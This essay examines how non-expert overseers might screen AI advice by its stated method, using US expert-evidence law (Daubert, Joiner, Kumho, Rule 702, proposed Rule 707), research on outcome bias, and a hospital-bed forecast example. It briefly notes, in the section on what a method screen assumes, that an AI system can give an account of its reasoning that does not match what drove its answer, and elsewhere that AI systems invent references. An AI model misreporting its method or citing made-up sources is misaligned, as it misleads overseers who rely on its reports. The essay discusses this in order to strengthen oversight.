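# Judging AI advisors by their stated methods rather than their conclusions

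## Advice that the overseer cannot check

An AI advisor is an AI system that gives a forecast or recommendation on which a person may act. The overseer is the person who decides whether to accept the advice. Overseers often know little about the subject, and they often have to decide before anyone can find out whether the advice was right. One proposal for such cases is that the overseer should set aside the conclusion (the forecast or recommendation) and examine the stated method, meaning the data, steps and assumptions the advisor says it used. A method screen is a procedure that accepts or rejects advice on this basis.

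Since the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, US judges have kept unreliable expert testimony from juries largely by examining how the expert reached their conclusions. *Treat Your AI Like an Opposing Expert* (2026), a note to attorneys from the law firm Faegre Drinker, recommends treating AI output like the opinion of the other side's expert, who cannot simply assert that the data support the conclusion.

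Suppose that in October an AI advisor tells a county health official that winter demand has a 70% chance of exceeding hospital capacity, and recommends leasing 200 beds. Its stated method is to take the record of the last ten winters and adjust it for vaccination uptake and early case counts. The official has no statistical training and must decide whether to sign the lease before winter begins. The official can confirm that the county has records for ten winters, and perhaps that the advisor copied them correctly. It is much harder for the official to judge whether ten winters are enough, or whether the adjustment for vaccination is close to the right size.

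### Checking a conclusion and checking a method

Some AI advice needs no method screen because people can check the conclusion itself. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, found with Anthropic's AI model Claude. The proof filled about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. That was too long for anyone to read overnight, but the next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors, two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly the vetted statement, and several separately written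 checking programs accepted the proof.

Only checking the statement required mathematical judgment. The rest was mechanical and did not require anyone to follow the ideas. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reported four more machine checks, all without errors. The same page offers a guide to the proof for human readers. On November 22, the guide was still a 265-page working draft that rested the argument on thirteen numbered hypotheses and proved none of them outright. Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, would enter such a finding in the scientific record as verified but not yet understood. Verification is enough for someone who doesn't know number theory and only needs to know whether the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis is true.

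The official has no comparable way to check the advice. The official must decide whether to sign the lease before the winter that the forecast covers. Even afterward, one winter cannot show that 70% was the right number, because if it was, about three such winters in ten would still pass without an overflow.

The recommendation is harder still to check, because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. The county will go through the winter only once, with the extra beds or without them. If the official signs and the wards fill up, nobody will see how many patients neighboring hospitals could have taken instead. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (Levy, 2024) gives the example of a mechanic who replaces a car's brake pads. If the new pads work well, that is evidence that the mechanic knows how to fit brake pads, but hardly any evidence that the car needed them.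 The customer could compare experiences with friends who use other mechanics, but the friends may drive differently, and a proper comparison would require randomly assigning a large sample of drivers to mechanics.

For some work, no later event shows whether the advice was right. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, worry about this in AI safety research, much of which lacks clear criteria for success and invites systematic errors in human judgment. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, distinguishes evaluating an AI system's output from evaluating the process behind it, and hopes that evaluating the process can help where evaluating the output is weak. A method screen is a modest form of process evaluation, available to someone who can do little more than ask questions and read the answers.

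### Why a known outcome can mislead

Waiting until spring to see how the winter went would not fully solve the official's problem. People do judge advice by its results, but they give those results too much weight. Outcome bias is the tendency to let the result of a decision affect one's judgment of the decision even when the result has no bearing on how good it was.

The classic experiments are in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988). In one case, a 55-year-old man has a heart condition that causes pain and has forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. Subjects rated the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), with a reminder to rate the thinking behind it. The average rating was 0.85 when the operation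 succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the physician knew the same things in both versions.

That first experiment had only 20 subjects, all undergraduates, and each saw both versions of a case. Across the matched pairs, they rated the successful version higher 44% of the time and the failed version higher 9% of the time. A preregistered replication, *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), found the same bias in 692 people recruited online, each of whom saw only one version.

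Believing that outcomes should not count does not seem to reduce the bias much. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight subjects of the first experiment whether outcomes should count, and the seven who said no showed the bias anyway. In another experiment, subjects judged decisions about simple gambles, where nobody could suspect the decision maker of having private information. Their ratings also depended on the outcome of the option not taken. They gave a person who had accepted a sure $200 an average of 15.1, on a scale from −30 to 30, if the rejected gamble would have paid nothing, and 9.3 if it would have paid $300.

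In the last experiment the bias favored the worse decision maker. Students imagined a classmate choosing a deck of cards for both of them, and each would win $20 if the card drawn was red. One deck was half red, and the mix in the other was unknown. In one version the classmate drew from the unknown deck first and then switched to the half-red one. Switching makes more sense after a loss than after a win, since drawing a red card is some evidence that the unknown deck holds many red cards. Yet after two wins, 13 students became more willing to let the classmate choose for them again and 1 became less willing, while after two losses 3 became more willing and 12 less willing.

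Baron and Hershey acknowledge that outcomes have some value as evidence. An observer who does not know everything the decision maker knew can infer some of it from a result, and results over a run of similar decisions can correct mistaken probabilities. Both points apply to the official, who does not know everything that went into the 70%. But a single winter is weak evidence. Suppose a rival advisor had put the chance of an overflow at 40%. An overflow is 1.75 times as likely on the first figure as on the second (0.7 divided by 0.4), so an official who started out evenly divided between the two advisors should be about 64% confident in the first after a winter with an overflow and about 33% confident after a winter without one. An official who dismisses the first advisor after one quiet winter may be dismissing the better one, which is a reason to examine methods even when the outcome is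 known.

### How a novice can choose between experts

The problem is older than AI. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in the 1980s and 1990s that a layperson's trust in an expert is necessarily blind. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, thought this too pessimistic. He listed five kinds of evidence that a novice with no time to become an expert might use when two experts contradict each other.

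One is the arguments that the experts give. Goldman calls a statement esoteric if the novice cannot judge whether it is true, and exoteric if the novice can. Most of the premises in an expert's argument are esoteric, and the novice usually cannot judge how strongly they support the conclusion either, so the novice can seldom accept the conclusion directly from the argument. Goldman is more hopeful about an indirect route. If one expert answers every objection and the other repeatedly has no answer, the novice may infer that the first knows more, even without being able to judge the answers. He admits that a polished speaker, such as a well-coached witness, can create this impression falsely. This route also requires an opposing expert, and the official so far has only one advisor.

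Another is the agreement of other experts, which counts for less than it seems to if they depend on one another. Goldman shows why with a little probability. Let H be the claim in question, and let X and Y be the events that two experts believe it. X's belief should raise the novice's confidence in H according to the ratio

P(X | H) / P(X | not H),

which compares how likely X is to believe the claim if it is true with how likely X is to believe it if it is false. If Y agrees, the novice multiplies this by

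P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H).

Suppose that experts X and Y each accept 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. If X accepts a claim, the odds that it is true rise by a factor of 4. If Y judges the claim independently and also accepts it, the odds rise by another factor of 4, for a total of 16. If Y believes whatever X believes, Y's agreement adds nothing, and the total stays at 4 however many such followers there are. The same is true if Y sometimes departs from X but is as likely to go along with X when X is wrong as when X is right. For this reason, an official who puts the same question to the same AI system five times may learn little more than from asking once.

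The novice can also ask what third parties think of the experts. Goldman counts degrees and professional accreditation as evidence of this, since they record the approval of people established in the field. The nearest equivalent for an AI advisor is probably a published evaluation by an outside body.

A novice can often learn about interests and biases more easily than about anything else on the list. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-funded studies reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. The official should want to know whether the firm supplying the advisor also earns a commission on leased beds.

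Goldman thinks that track records, the last item, may be the novice's best evidence. He argues that novices can use them because a statement that only experts can judge at one time may be one that anyone can check later. In 2000 ordinary people could not say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on the day will know. Similarly, by March the official can check the forecast of hospital demand by counting the patients, and can also score any forecasts the advisor made for earlier winters or other counties. Often no such record is available, as Goldman concedes of jurors, who cannot leave the courtroom to look one up.

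### What a method screen assumes

A method screen relies mainly on the first of these sources, the expert's arguments, and requires the novice to judge them directly, which Goldman thought was the hardest route. In practice it also uses the other sources. Two of the *Daubert* considerations are whether a method has passed peer review and whether the field generally accepts it, and Goldman points out that both are appeals to the opinions of other experts. Asking how often a method has been wrong is a request for a track record. So the official who asks about the ten winters may need statistics to assess the answer, or may need only to make a phone call or count something.

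The screen can improve the official's decisions only if three assumptions hold:

- The overseer can tell a good method from a bad one. The official has to notice if, say, the advisor adjusted for vaccination in a way that counts the same effect twice.
- The stated method is the one the advisor used. An AI system can write a respectable account of its reasoning that does not match what drove its answer, and then the official is examining the wrong thing.
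- Good methods yield better advice. A careful analysis of ten winters may do no better than a crude guess if this winter brings a virus unlike any of the ten.

Each of these can fail while the others hold. The last can also fail in the other direction, when something works but nobody can explain why. Heidari and Mohseni mention lithium and general anesthesia, which doctors used for decades because they worked, without fully understanding how. An overseer who required a complete explanation would have rejected both.

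### Whether anyone can verify a method they do not understand

One objection to the first assumption is that officials can verify a method only if they understand it, and in that case they hardly need the advice. On this view, screening advisors by method leaves officials just as ignorant as before, but about the method instead of the conclusion.

Levy makes a version of this argument against Goldman's whole list. A novice has to understand the subject to know whether a smooth rebuttal is a good one. Judging whether agreeing experts are independent enough requires knowing how much scientists in that field ought to rely on one another, which differs from field to field. A novice who turns to third-party appraisers has to decide which appraisers to trust, and in long-running disputes the two sides contest the track records. Philosophers call it "epistemic trespassing" when experts pass judgment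 on questions outside their own field, and they generally regard the results as unreliable. Levy argues that a novice who weighs up experts is doing the same thing with less preparation. He accepts that people use Goldman's criteria and even gain knowledge by them, but he thinks people can only use them to extend existing trust to new sources, so the criteria help least when someone doesn't know whom to trust.

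This is persuasive for the cases Levy has most in mind, such as climate change and COVID lockdowns, where capable people on both sides have spent years preparing answers. It is less persuasive for the county, because no organized party disputes how many patients its hospitals admitted in past winters. The official can also understand some faults without understanding the whole method. If the advisor's ten winters include two in which the largest hospital was closed for repairs, the official can see that something may be wrong without having studied statistics. As Goldman replied to Hardwig, a novice who lacks the expert's reasons can still have his own reasons for thinking they are good or bad.

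But part of the objection still holds. It is much easier to find a fault you can understand than to establish that there are no others, and the official still cannot check the size of the vaccination adjustment. Carlsmith has a similar doubt about giving non-experts better tools, and finds it hard to imagine average crowd workers successfully evaluating new research in string theory, however much help they have.

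How much this matters may depend on whether anyone else understands the method. Heidari and Mohseni argue that relying on a human expert is acceptable because someone still understands the reasoning, and others can question that person and hold them to account, whereas there may be no one who understands an AI system's output. They also argue that confirming an AI system's reliability requires a check that does not depend entirely on the system. The bed forecast is an easy case because its stated method is ordinary enough for a hospital statistician to follow, though the official would need to find one before the lease is due.

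## Which questions to ask about a method, taken from the rules for expert witnesses

US judges face a version of the official's problem whenever a party to a lawsuit calls an expert. A judge trained in law has to decide whether testimony from a toxicologist or a tire engineer is reliable enough for a jury to hear, often before the science has settled. Lawyers call this gatekeeping. Over three decades, the Supreme Court and the drafters of the federal evidence rules have worked out what judges should consider, and the drafters have recently been trying to extend those criteria to AI.

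### What *Daubert* decided

Jason Daubert and Eric Schuller had serious birth defects. Their mothers had taken Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, and the families sued its maker, Merrell Dow. The company's expert had reviewed more than 30 published studies covering over 130,000 patients, none of which found that Bendectin caused malformations in humans. The families responded with eight experts, who relied on test-tube and animal studies, the drug's chemical resemblance to substances known to cause birth defects, and a reanalysis of the published human data.

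The lower courts refused to consider this evidence. The appeals court applied a test from *Frye v. United States*, a 1923 decision about a forerunner of the lie detector. The test required a scientific technique to be generally accepted in its field. Nobody had published or peer-reviewed the families' reanalysis.

In 1993 the Supreme Court held that the Federal Rules of Evidence, which Congress enacted in 1975, had displaced the *Frye* test. Judges should instead ask whether an expert's reasoning is scientifically valid and whether it applies to the facts in dispute. The Court offered four considerations, now known as the *Daubert* factors:

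- **Testing.** Can anyone test the theory or technique, and has anyone done so?
- **Peer review and publication.** Other scientists are more likely to find the flaws in published work. The Court did not make publication a requirement, because some sound work is too new or too specialized to have appeared in print.
- **Error rate and standards.** How often does the technique give wrong results, and do any standards control how people use it? The Court's examples came from the identification of voices by spectrogram, where one appeals court had looked at error rates and another at a professional body's standards.
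- **General acceptance.** The old *Frye* test survives as one consideration among several. The law professor Edward Cheng has since proposed making expert consensus the whole test.

The Court called the inquiry flexible and said the list was not a definitive checklist. It also required "fit", which means the expert's knowledge must bear on the question the jury has to answer. For example, astronomy can show whether a certain night was dark, but not that a full moon made someone behave irrationally, unless there is further evidence of a link.

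Judges were to focus "solely on principles and methodology, not on the conclusions that they generate." They would decide what the jury could hear, and cross-examination and opposing evidence would deal with testimony that was shaky but admissible. Chief Justice Rehnquist agreed about *Frye* but thought the Court should have stopped there. He wrote that he did not know what it meant for a theory's scientific status to depend on its "falsifiability", and he suspected that some trial judges would not know either. Researchers later surveyed judges to examine this concern.

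The families won in the Supreme Court but lost the case. In 1995 the appeals court applied the new test and excluded their experts again, partly because none of them had based his testimony on research he had done independently of the lawsuit.

### When the conclusion outruns the data

The instruction to ignore conclusions stood unqualified for about four years. Robert Joiner, an electrician in Thomasville, Georgia, had to put his hands and arms into the fluid that cooled the city's transformers for his work. Some of that fluid contained PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals. Joiner developed lung cancer and sued General Electric and other companies. He had also smoked for about eight years, but his experts said the PCBs had helped bring on the cancer.

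They cited experiments in which infant mice developed tumors after researchers injected them with massive doses of PCBs. Joiner was an adult with much lower exposure and a different kind of cancer. The experts also cited four studies of people. In the first, at an Italian factory, the researchers were unwilling to blame PCBs for the lung cancer deaths they found. The second found an increase too small to be statistically significant, the third did not mention PCBs, and the subjects of the fourth had also been exposed to other possible carcinogens.

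In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the testimony. Joiner had argued that the judge broke *Daubert*'s rule by disagreeing with the experts' conclusions. Rehnquist, writing for the Court this time, replied that conclusions and methodology "are not entirely distinct from one another." Experts commonly extrapolate from data, but a judge need not accept an opinion connected to the data only by the expert's word. The judge may find "too great an analytical gap" between the data and the opinion.

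Justice Stevens dissented on this point. Joiner's experts had weighed all the studies together, much as the Environmental Protection Agency does when it assesses risks, and he saw nothing inherently unscientific in that. His objection matters for any method screen, because several weak pieces of evidence can add up to a fairly strong case, and an overseer who rejects each piece separately will miss it. Still, under *Joiner*, an overseer can treat a conclusion that seems far too strong for the data as a reason to look harder at the method, which a strict reading of *Daubert* would not allow.

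### Experts who rely on experience

*Daubert* concerned scientists, but many experts are not scientists. In July 1993 a rear tire blew out on Patrick Carmichael's minivan, killing one passenger and injuring others. The family's expert, Dennis Carlson, had worked for years as an engineer at Michelin and judged failed tires mainly by looking at and feeling them. He reasoned that a tire abused by underinflation or overloading would show at least two of four physical signs, such as extra tread wear on the shoulder. If a tire showed fewer than two, he concluded that a defect had caused the failure.

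The tire was bald in places and had two badly repaired punctures. Carlson found some trace of all four signs, decided that none was significant, and blamed a defect. He could not say whether the tire had traveled more than 10,000 miles, or more than 50,000. He formed his first opinion from photographs and did not inspect the tire itself until the morning of his deposition.

In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the Court held that judges must act as gatekeepers for every kind of expert, and that the trial judge was entitled to exclude Carlson. Experts could still rely on experience, but a judge might ask whether others in the trade would accept the preparation of a perfume tester who claims to distinguish 140 odors at a sniff, or how often an engineer's experience-based method has been wrong. The Court wanted experts to be as rigorous in court as in their ordinary professional work. It also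 warned that general acceptance within a field means little if the whole field is unreliable, as with astrology.

An AI advisor often resembles Carlson more than it resembles an epidemiologist. If the official asks how it chose the size of the vaccination adjustment and the advisor answers that the size reflects general patterns in respiratory disease, the advisor is appealing to experience. The official can follow up, as Carlson's case suggests, by asking what rule the advisor applied and whether it would have reached the same result from the same signs in another year.

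### The four requirements of Rule 702

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence now contains most of this in a few lines. A qualified expert may testify if the party offering the testimony shows that it is more likely than not that:

- the expert's specialized knowledge will help the judge or jury to understand the evidence or decide a fact;
- the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data;
- it is the product of reliable principles and methods; and
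- the opinion reflects a reliable application of those principles and methods to the facts of the case.

The drafters added the last three requirements in 2000 and amended the rule again in December 2023. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), a group of judges and lawyers that drafts changes to these rules, explains that many courts had been treating the requirements as questions of weight. A judge who doubted whether an expert had enough data would let the testimony in and leave the jury to discount it. The amended rule explicitly states that the party offering the expert has to persuade the judge on each requirement before the jury hears the testimony.

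The other change concerned overstatement. The last requirement used to be that the expert "has reliably applied" the methods. Now the expert's opinion must also stay within what the methods can support. The accompanying note warns forensic experts against claiming absolute certainty when their method is subjective and could therefore be wrong. For example, an examiner may have good reason to think that two marks match without having good reason to claim that only one tool could have made them.

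The burden of proof may be the most useful part of the rule for an overseer. If the advisor cannot show where its adjustment came from, that alone counts against the advice, and the official doesn't have to prove that the forecast is unsound.

### Proposed Rule 707 and AI output without an expert

Rule 702 already applies when a human expert relies on an AI system, but there is a gap when no expert testifies. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) includes an abstract in which law professor Jeffrey Bellin points out that no evidence rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant did it. The committee's own example is facial recognition evidence from a witness who only ran the software.

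In November 2024, Daniel Capra, the law professor who assists the committee, outlined a remedy in comments reported in Law360's *Judiciary Advisers Back Development Of AI Evidence Rules*. He said a machine's opinion should be tested under *Daubert* if the same opinion from a human witness would be. The following May, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) recommended releasing a new Rule 707 for public comment. Under the proposed rule, "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert would have to meet Rule 702's four requirements if Rule 702 would have applied to the same evidence from a witness. The output of simple scientific instruments was exempt.

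The agenda book of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) records two hearings and more than 70 written comments. Most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. The American Association for Justice (AAJ, 2026), which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, doubted that judges would apply the rule consistently. It also noted that a mercury thermometer, one of the committee's examples of a simple instrument, doesn't generate evidence by machine. Some commenters wanted the rule to have its own standards instead of borrowing those of Rule 702.

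Commenters also disagreed about whether there was a problem to solve. One witness had searched the case law and found no example of anyone offering the conclusions of generative AI without an expert (U.S. Courts, 2026). The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. The American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed the rule as a way to stop parties from using AI to get around the safeguards for human experts. The Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market legal group, feared in *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) that the rule would instead encourage parties to offer unreliable evidence.

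The hardest disagreement was over whether courts should ever admit AI evidence without an expert to vouch for it. Some commenters said never, while others thought unbiased validation tests could be enough. The committee's May 2026 redraft ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output, but lets a judge rely on other proof in exceptional circumstances. It keeps the four requirements and demands advance notice to the other side. The rule now refers to "artificial intelligence", defined broadly enough to cover any machine-based system that makes predictions or recommendations for human-defined objectives.

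The draft note to the rule contains the nearest thing to an official list of questions about an AI system's method. Judges would usually consider:

- whether the inputs are sufficient, including whether the training data represent the population in the case;
- whether anyone has validated the process in circumstances similar enough to the case;
- what records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output;
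- whether people independent of the developer have evaluated the system, and whether they and the opposing party can get access to it; and
- whether the opposing party has learned enough about how and why the process works, including what a human expert would have had to disclose.

The note also covers systems whose results nobody can explain. In most such cases, the judge should find that the party has not shown the method to be reliable. But the party can overcome this by having an expert show how developers trained the system and by proving, for example through validation studies, that it has a low error rate. The drafters set out to write a test of methods but ended up accepting evidence of good enough results instead, so an opaque advisor can pass if it has a strong record but should fail if it has none.

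Rule 707 is still a draft and binds no court. The committee decided in May 2026 to hear from technology experts in the autumn before going further. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version of the rule was more than three years from taking effect. The committee met in Boston on October 15, and Brinsa (2026), in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, reports that the session opened with a panel on deepfakes. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI project. The draft's list of considerations is still useful to an overseer, who needs good questions whether or not they are binding.

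### Eight questions for an AI advisor

The table rephrases these rules as questions an overseer can ask an AI advisor. The last column matters as much as the others, because if nobody can verify a good answer, the overseer knows only that it is well written.

| Question | A good answer contains | What counts against the advice | Can a non-expert verify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Does the method address the decision I have to make? | The exact quantity forecast, and how it bears on the choice | A forecast of one thing used to justify another | Usually, by comparing the forecast with the decision |
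| 2. What data did you use, and what did you leave out? | Sources, dates, gaps, and reasons to think the past cases resemble this one | "Extensive data", or records that nobody can find | Whether the data exist, yes. Whether they are enough, often not |
| 3. How did the method do on cases it had not seen? | Forecasts of similar past cases, made only from what people knew at the time | A close fit to the same data that shaped the method | In part, by comparing old forecasts with events |
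| 4. How often is it wrong, and in which direction? | An error rate, the number of cases behind it, and separate counts of misses and false alarms | No figure, or a figure from a different task | The counting, yes. Whether the cases are comparable, in part |
| 5. What rule fixed each adjustment? | A rule that predates the answer and gives the same result each time | Adjustments that change from one run to the next | Consistency, yes. Whether the rule is right, no |
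| 6. Who else has examined or used this method? | Named outside reviewers or users, including critics | Only the developer's word, or references that do not exist | Whether they exist, yes. How good they are, less easily |
| 7. How do you get from the data to the conclusion? | Each step, a range, and what would change the answer | More precision or certainty than the data allow | Large gaps, sometimes. Small ones, rarely |
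| 8. What else could explain the pattern? | Rival explanations, with the evidence for and against each | "Nothing", or a rival dismissed without a reason | Often, with local knowledge |

One unsatisfactory answer is not always a reason to reject the advice, because these questions, like the *Daubert* factors, are not a checklist. For example, a brand-new method will do badly on the sixth question even if it is good. The first question is an exception, because a method that does not address the decision cannot support it, however well it does on the other questions.

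### Questioning the bed forecast

The official's first question exposes a weakness in the advice. The advisor's 70% chance that demand will exceed capacity does not by itself support leasing 200 beds. If a shortfall usually means 30 patients without beds, 200 beds are far too many. The official can apply this test, which is *Daubert*'s requirement of fit, without using statistics. The official should ask how likely the shortfall is to exceed 50, 100 and 200 beds, and whether "capacity" means the beds the hospitals own or the beds they can staff.

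To check the data, the official can call the hospitals and compare a few of the advisor's figures with theirs. The official can also ask about odd years. For an advisor writing in 2026, the last ten winters include 2020–21, when COVID-19 filled many hospitals and influenza almost disappeared. A good answer would explain how the method treats that winter and how much the forecast changes without it, and a reply that the advisor used all available data would not answer the question.

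The advisor could test the method by forecasting each past winter as if from October of that year. Final vaccination figures become available only when the winter is well under way or over, so a method that uses them will look more accurate on past winters than it could have been at the time. A careful non-expert can catch this problem by asking which of the numbers anyone had in October. The error rate is harder to estimate, because ten winters give the method few chances to be wrong, and the official might reasonably ask for results from other counties as well.

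The fifth question concerns the vaccination adjustment, where the advisor is most likely to do what Carlson did with his tire. The official can ask how much the forecast would change if uptake fell by ten percentage points, and whether the advisor applied the same rule to all ten past winters. Another easy test is to give the advisor the same data in a new conversation. If its answer drops from 70% to 45%, it isn't using a stable rule for the adjustment. Even if the answer holds steady, the rule may still be wrong, and the official needs a statistician to check it.

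Outside review may take only a call or two. If the advisor says the state health department uses a similar method, someone there can confirm it. The official should look up any article the advisor cites, because AI systems sometimes invent references.

The seventh question draws on *Joiner*. Suppose that demand exceeded capacity in seven of the ten winters. Even if the winters were independent of one another and nothing had changed since, a standard 95% confidence interval for the underlying chance would run from about 35% to about 93%. The adjustments for vaccination and early case counts might narrow that range, but the advisor would have to show how. An official who cannot calculate the interval can still ask for one and be suspicious of an advisor that insists on 70% and rules out 60%.

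The official may have an advantage over the advisor on the last question. The hospitals may have turned patients away in two of those winters because they were short of nurses, not beds. In that case the record overstates the need for beds, and the 200 leased ones would stand empty because there would be no one to staff them. A county official might well remember the nursing shortage, which might not appear in the admissions data.

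### Where the comparison with a courtroom fails

A human expert testifies under oath and can face prosecution for lying. An expert who misdescribes a method may also lose a license or future clients. These penalties give a judge some reason to believe the expert's account of the method, though they don't guarantee honesty. An AI advisor has no oath, license or career at stake. Its developer has a reputation to protect, but that reputation probably doesn't depend on one county's bed forecast. The advisor's description of its own method therefore deserves less trust than an expert's until the official has checked some of it against another source.

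On the other hand, the official can question an AI advisor far more thoroughly than any lawyer can question a witness. The committee regards the lack of cross-examination as a serious weakness of AI evidence. It therefore doubts that the rule against hearsay, meaning secondhand statements, is adequate for such evidence, though Bellin would extend the rule to statements by AI systems and thinks its framework surprisingly well suited to them. In *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, Lawyers for Civil Justice, a coalition of businesses and defense lawyers, likewise asks whether the other side can meaningfully test AI evidence at trial without an expert to cross-examine. These worries make sense for a facial recognition score on a printout, but they apply less well to an advisor that will answer follow-up questions at length.

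The official can remove one winter from the data and run the forecast again, or change the vaccination figure and see whether the answer moves in the right direction. The official can also ask the advisor to argue against the lease in a new conversation, where it has no access to its earlier answer. A human witness can't start afresh in this way because they remember their earlier testimony.

An official who wants to avoid the cost of the lease could keep asking until the advisor gives the answer they want, so it is better to fix the questions and the number of reruns in advance. The developer might also replace the model between October and December, and results for the old version may not hold for the new one. The official should therefore note which version gave the advice and keep a copy of the exchange.

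The judge also had help that the county official lacks. Merrell Dow's lawyers had good reason to look for weaknesses in the families' evidence and the money to hire someone to find them, so the judge only had to assess the objections they raised. The official has to think of objections alone or ask the advisor for them.

Finally, the burden of proof determines what happens after a judge excludes an expert. The party that bears it goes without the evidence and often loses, as the Daubert and Schuller families did. The official has no similar rule to follow after rejecting the forecast, and must still decide how many beds the county needs. If the official leaves the lease unsigned, the county could run short of beds in a harsh winter.

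## How well judges, lawyers and jurors spot a bad method

Rehnquist was not sure that every trial judge could apply the *Daubert* factors. Researchers have since tested how well judges, lawyers and mock jurors notice flaws in a method, and whether noticing a flaw changes their decisions.

### What judges know about scientific method

Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues (2001), in *Asking the gatekeepers*, surveyed a representative sample of 400 state judges about the *Daubert* factors. Only 5% showed a clear understanding of falsifiability, the idea that evidence must be capable of proving a scientific claim wrong. Only 4% clearly understood error rates. The judges disagreed about which factors mattered most but tended to give more weight to general acceptance.

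Ninety-one percent of the judges thought it was right for them to act as gatekeepers, but only 52% thought their education had prepared them for it, according to *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors*, Palo Alto University's summary of later research.

Judges seem to do better with error rates in evidence they see often. In *Judges and Forensic Science Education*, Garrett, Gardner and colleagues (2021) asked 164 judges from 39 states to estimate how often common forensic methods go wrong. On average, the judges underestimated the error rates of most methods, but by much less than lay people, lawyers and even some forensic practitioners did. They correctly rated DNA as the most reliable kind of evidence, and they rated bite marks and shoeprints as the least reliable. All of them had attended courses at the National Judicial College, so they may know more than most judges.

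An expert asked for an error rate may not know it. Murrie, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptions and estimates of error rates in forensic science*, surveyed 183 working forensic analysts, and most could not say where the error rates for their own field were published. Their estimates of those rates varied widely, and some were unrealistically low.

### Whether judges and lawyers reject flawed studies

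A judge who can't define an error rate for an interviewer might still recognize a bad study. To test this, psychologists write several versions of the same expert evidence that differ only in one flaw, and give each version to different people. If people can spot the flaw, they should reject the flawed version more often.

Most of these experiments concern internal validity, how far a study's design rules out other explanations of its result. They use three flaws. Suppose the AI advisor took its vaccination adjustment from a study that found hospital admissions fell by a fifth after a vaccination campaign.

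- **Missing control group.** The researchers looked only at counties that ran the campaign. Admissions might have fallen that winter anyway.
- **Confound.** The researchers did compare them with other counties, but the counties with a campaign also had younger residents, which could explain the difference.
- **Experimenter bias.** The staff who decided which admissions were due to influenza knew which counties had run the campaign, and may have found what they expected. Researchers prevent this by keeping such staff "blind" to that information.

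Kovera and McAuliff (2000), in *The effects of peer review and evidence quality on judge evaluations*, gave Florida judges a description of an expert's research in a hostile workplace case. The research was either valid or flawed, and either published in a peer-reviewed journal or not. Only 17% of the judges said they would admit the evidence, and neither the flaws nor peer review affected their decisions. When the judges explained those decisions, they very rarely mentioned the flaw.

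These judges were strict, but their strictness did not separate sound studies from flawed ones. The ratio that Goldman used for agreeing experts is 1 for a judge who admits 17% of sound studies and 17% of flawed ones. Learning that such a judge has admitted a study should not change your confidence in it.

Scientific training helped judges a little. Trained judges rated the valid study higher than untrained judges did, and the study with a confound lower. Training made no difference to how judges rated the study with no control group or the one with possible experimenter bias.

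The judges' decisions did follow their own opinion of the study's validity, so they were trying to keep out bad science. Their decisions were also related to how well they thought jurors, cross-examination and opposing experts would deal with any flaws. But mock jurors are less critical of scientific evidence in a trial than when they read it outside one, which suggests they assume that a judge has already checked it. The official could make the same mistake by assuming that whoever bought the AI advisor for the county had tested its forecasts.

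Lawyers who read the same research summaries as the judges rated the evidence higher when the field generally accepted it, whether or not the study was valid. 95% said they would move to exclude the testimony if they were on the other side, and most said they did this routinely with any expert who hurt their case. A judge therefore learns almost nothing from knowing that a lawyer has objected, although the reasons in the objection may still be useful.

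Chorn and Kovera ran a similar test in 2019 with 111 judges and 95 attorneys. The evidence was a psychologist's opinion about a litigant's intelligence. In one version, the psychologist used a highly reliable test and did not know what result to expect. In the second, she used the same test but expected a particular result. In the third, she had no expectation but used an unreliable test. The judges rated all three about equally and were no more likely to exclude the two flawed versions than the sound one. This time they admitted flawed evidence at high rates, but the testimony differed too much from the earlier experiment's to show that judges had become more lenient. The attorneys rated the unreliable test lower but were no more likely to try to exclude it.

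With about 37 judges for each version, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. Still, its result matches the earlier one's, and neither gives much reason to think that legal education teaches people to find these flaws.

### Which flaws jurors notice

Jurors are closer to the official's position, since most have neither legal nor scientific training. McAuliff, Kovera and Nunez reported in 2009 that mock jurors noticed when a study lacked a control group, but not when it had a confound or experimenter bias. McAuliff and Duckworth (2010), in *I Spy with My Little Eye*, found the same pattern with 223 adults eligible for jury service. Participants read about a child sexual abuse case in which the defense expert described his own study of witness memory. They rated the valid version of the study higher than the version without a control group, but no higher than the versions with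 a confound or experimenter bias.

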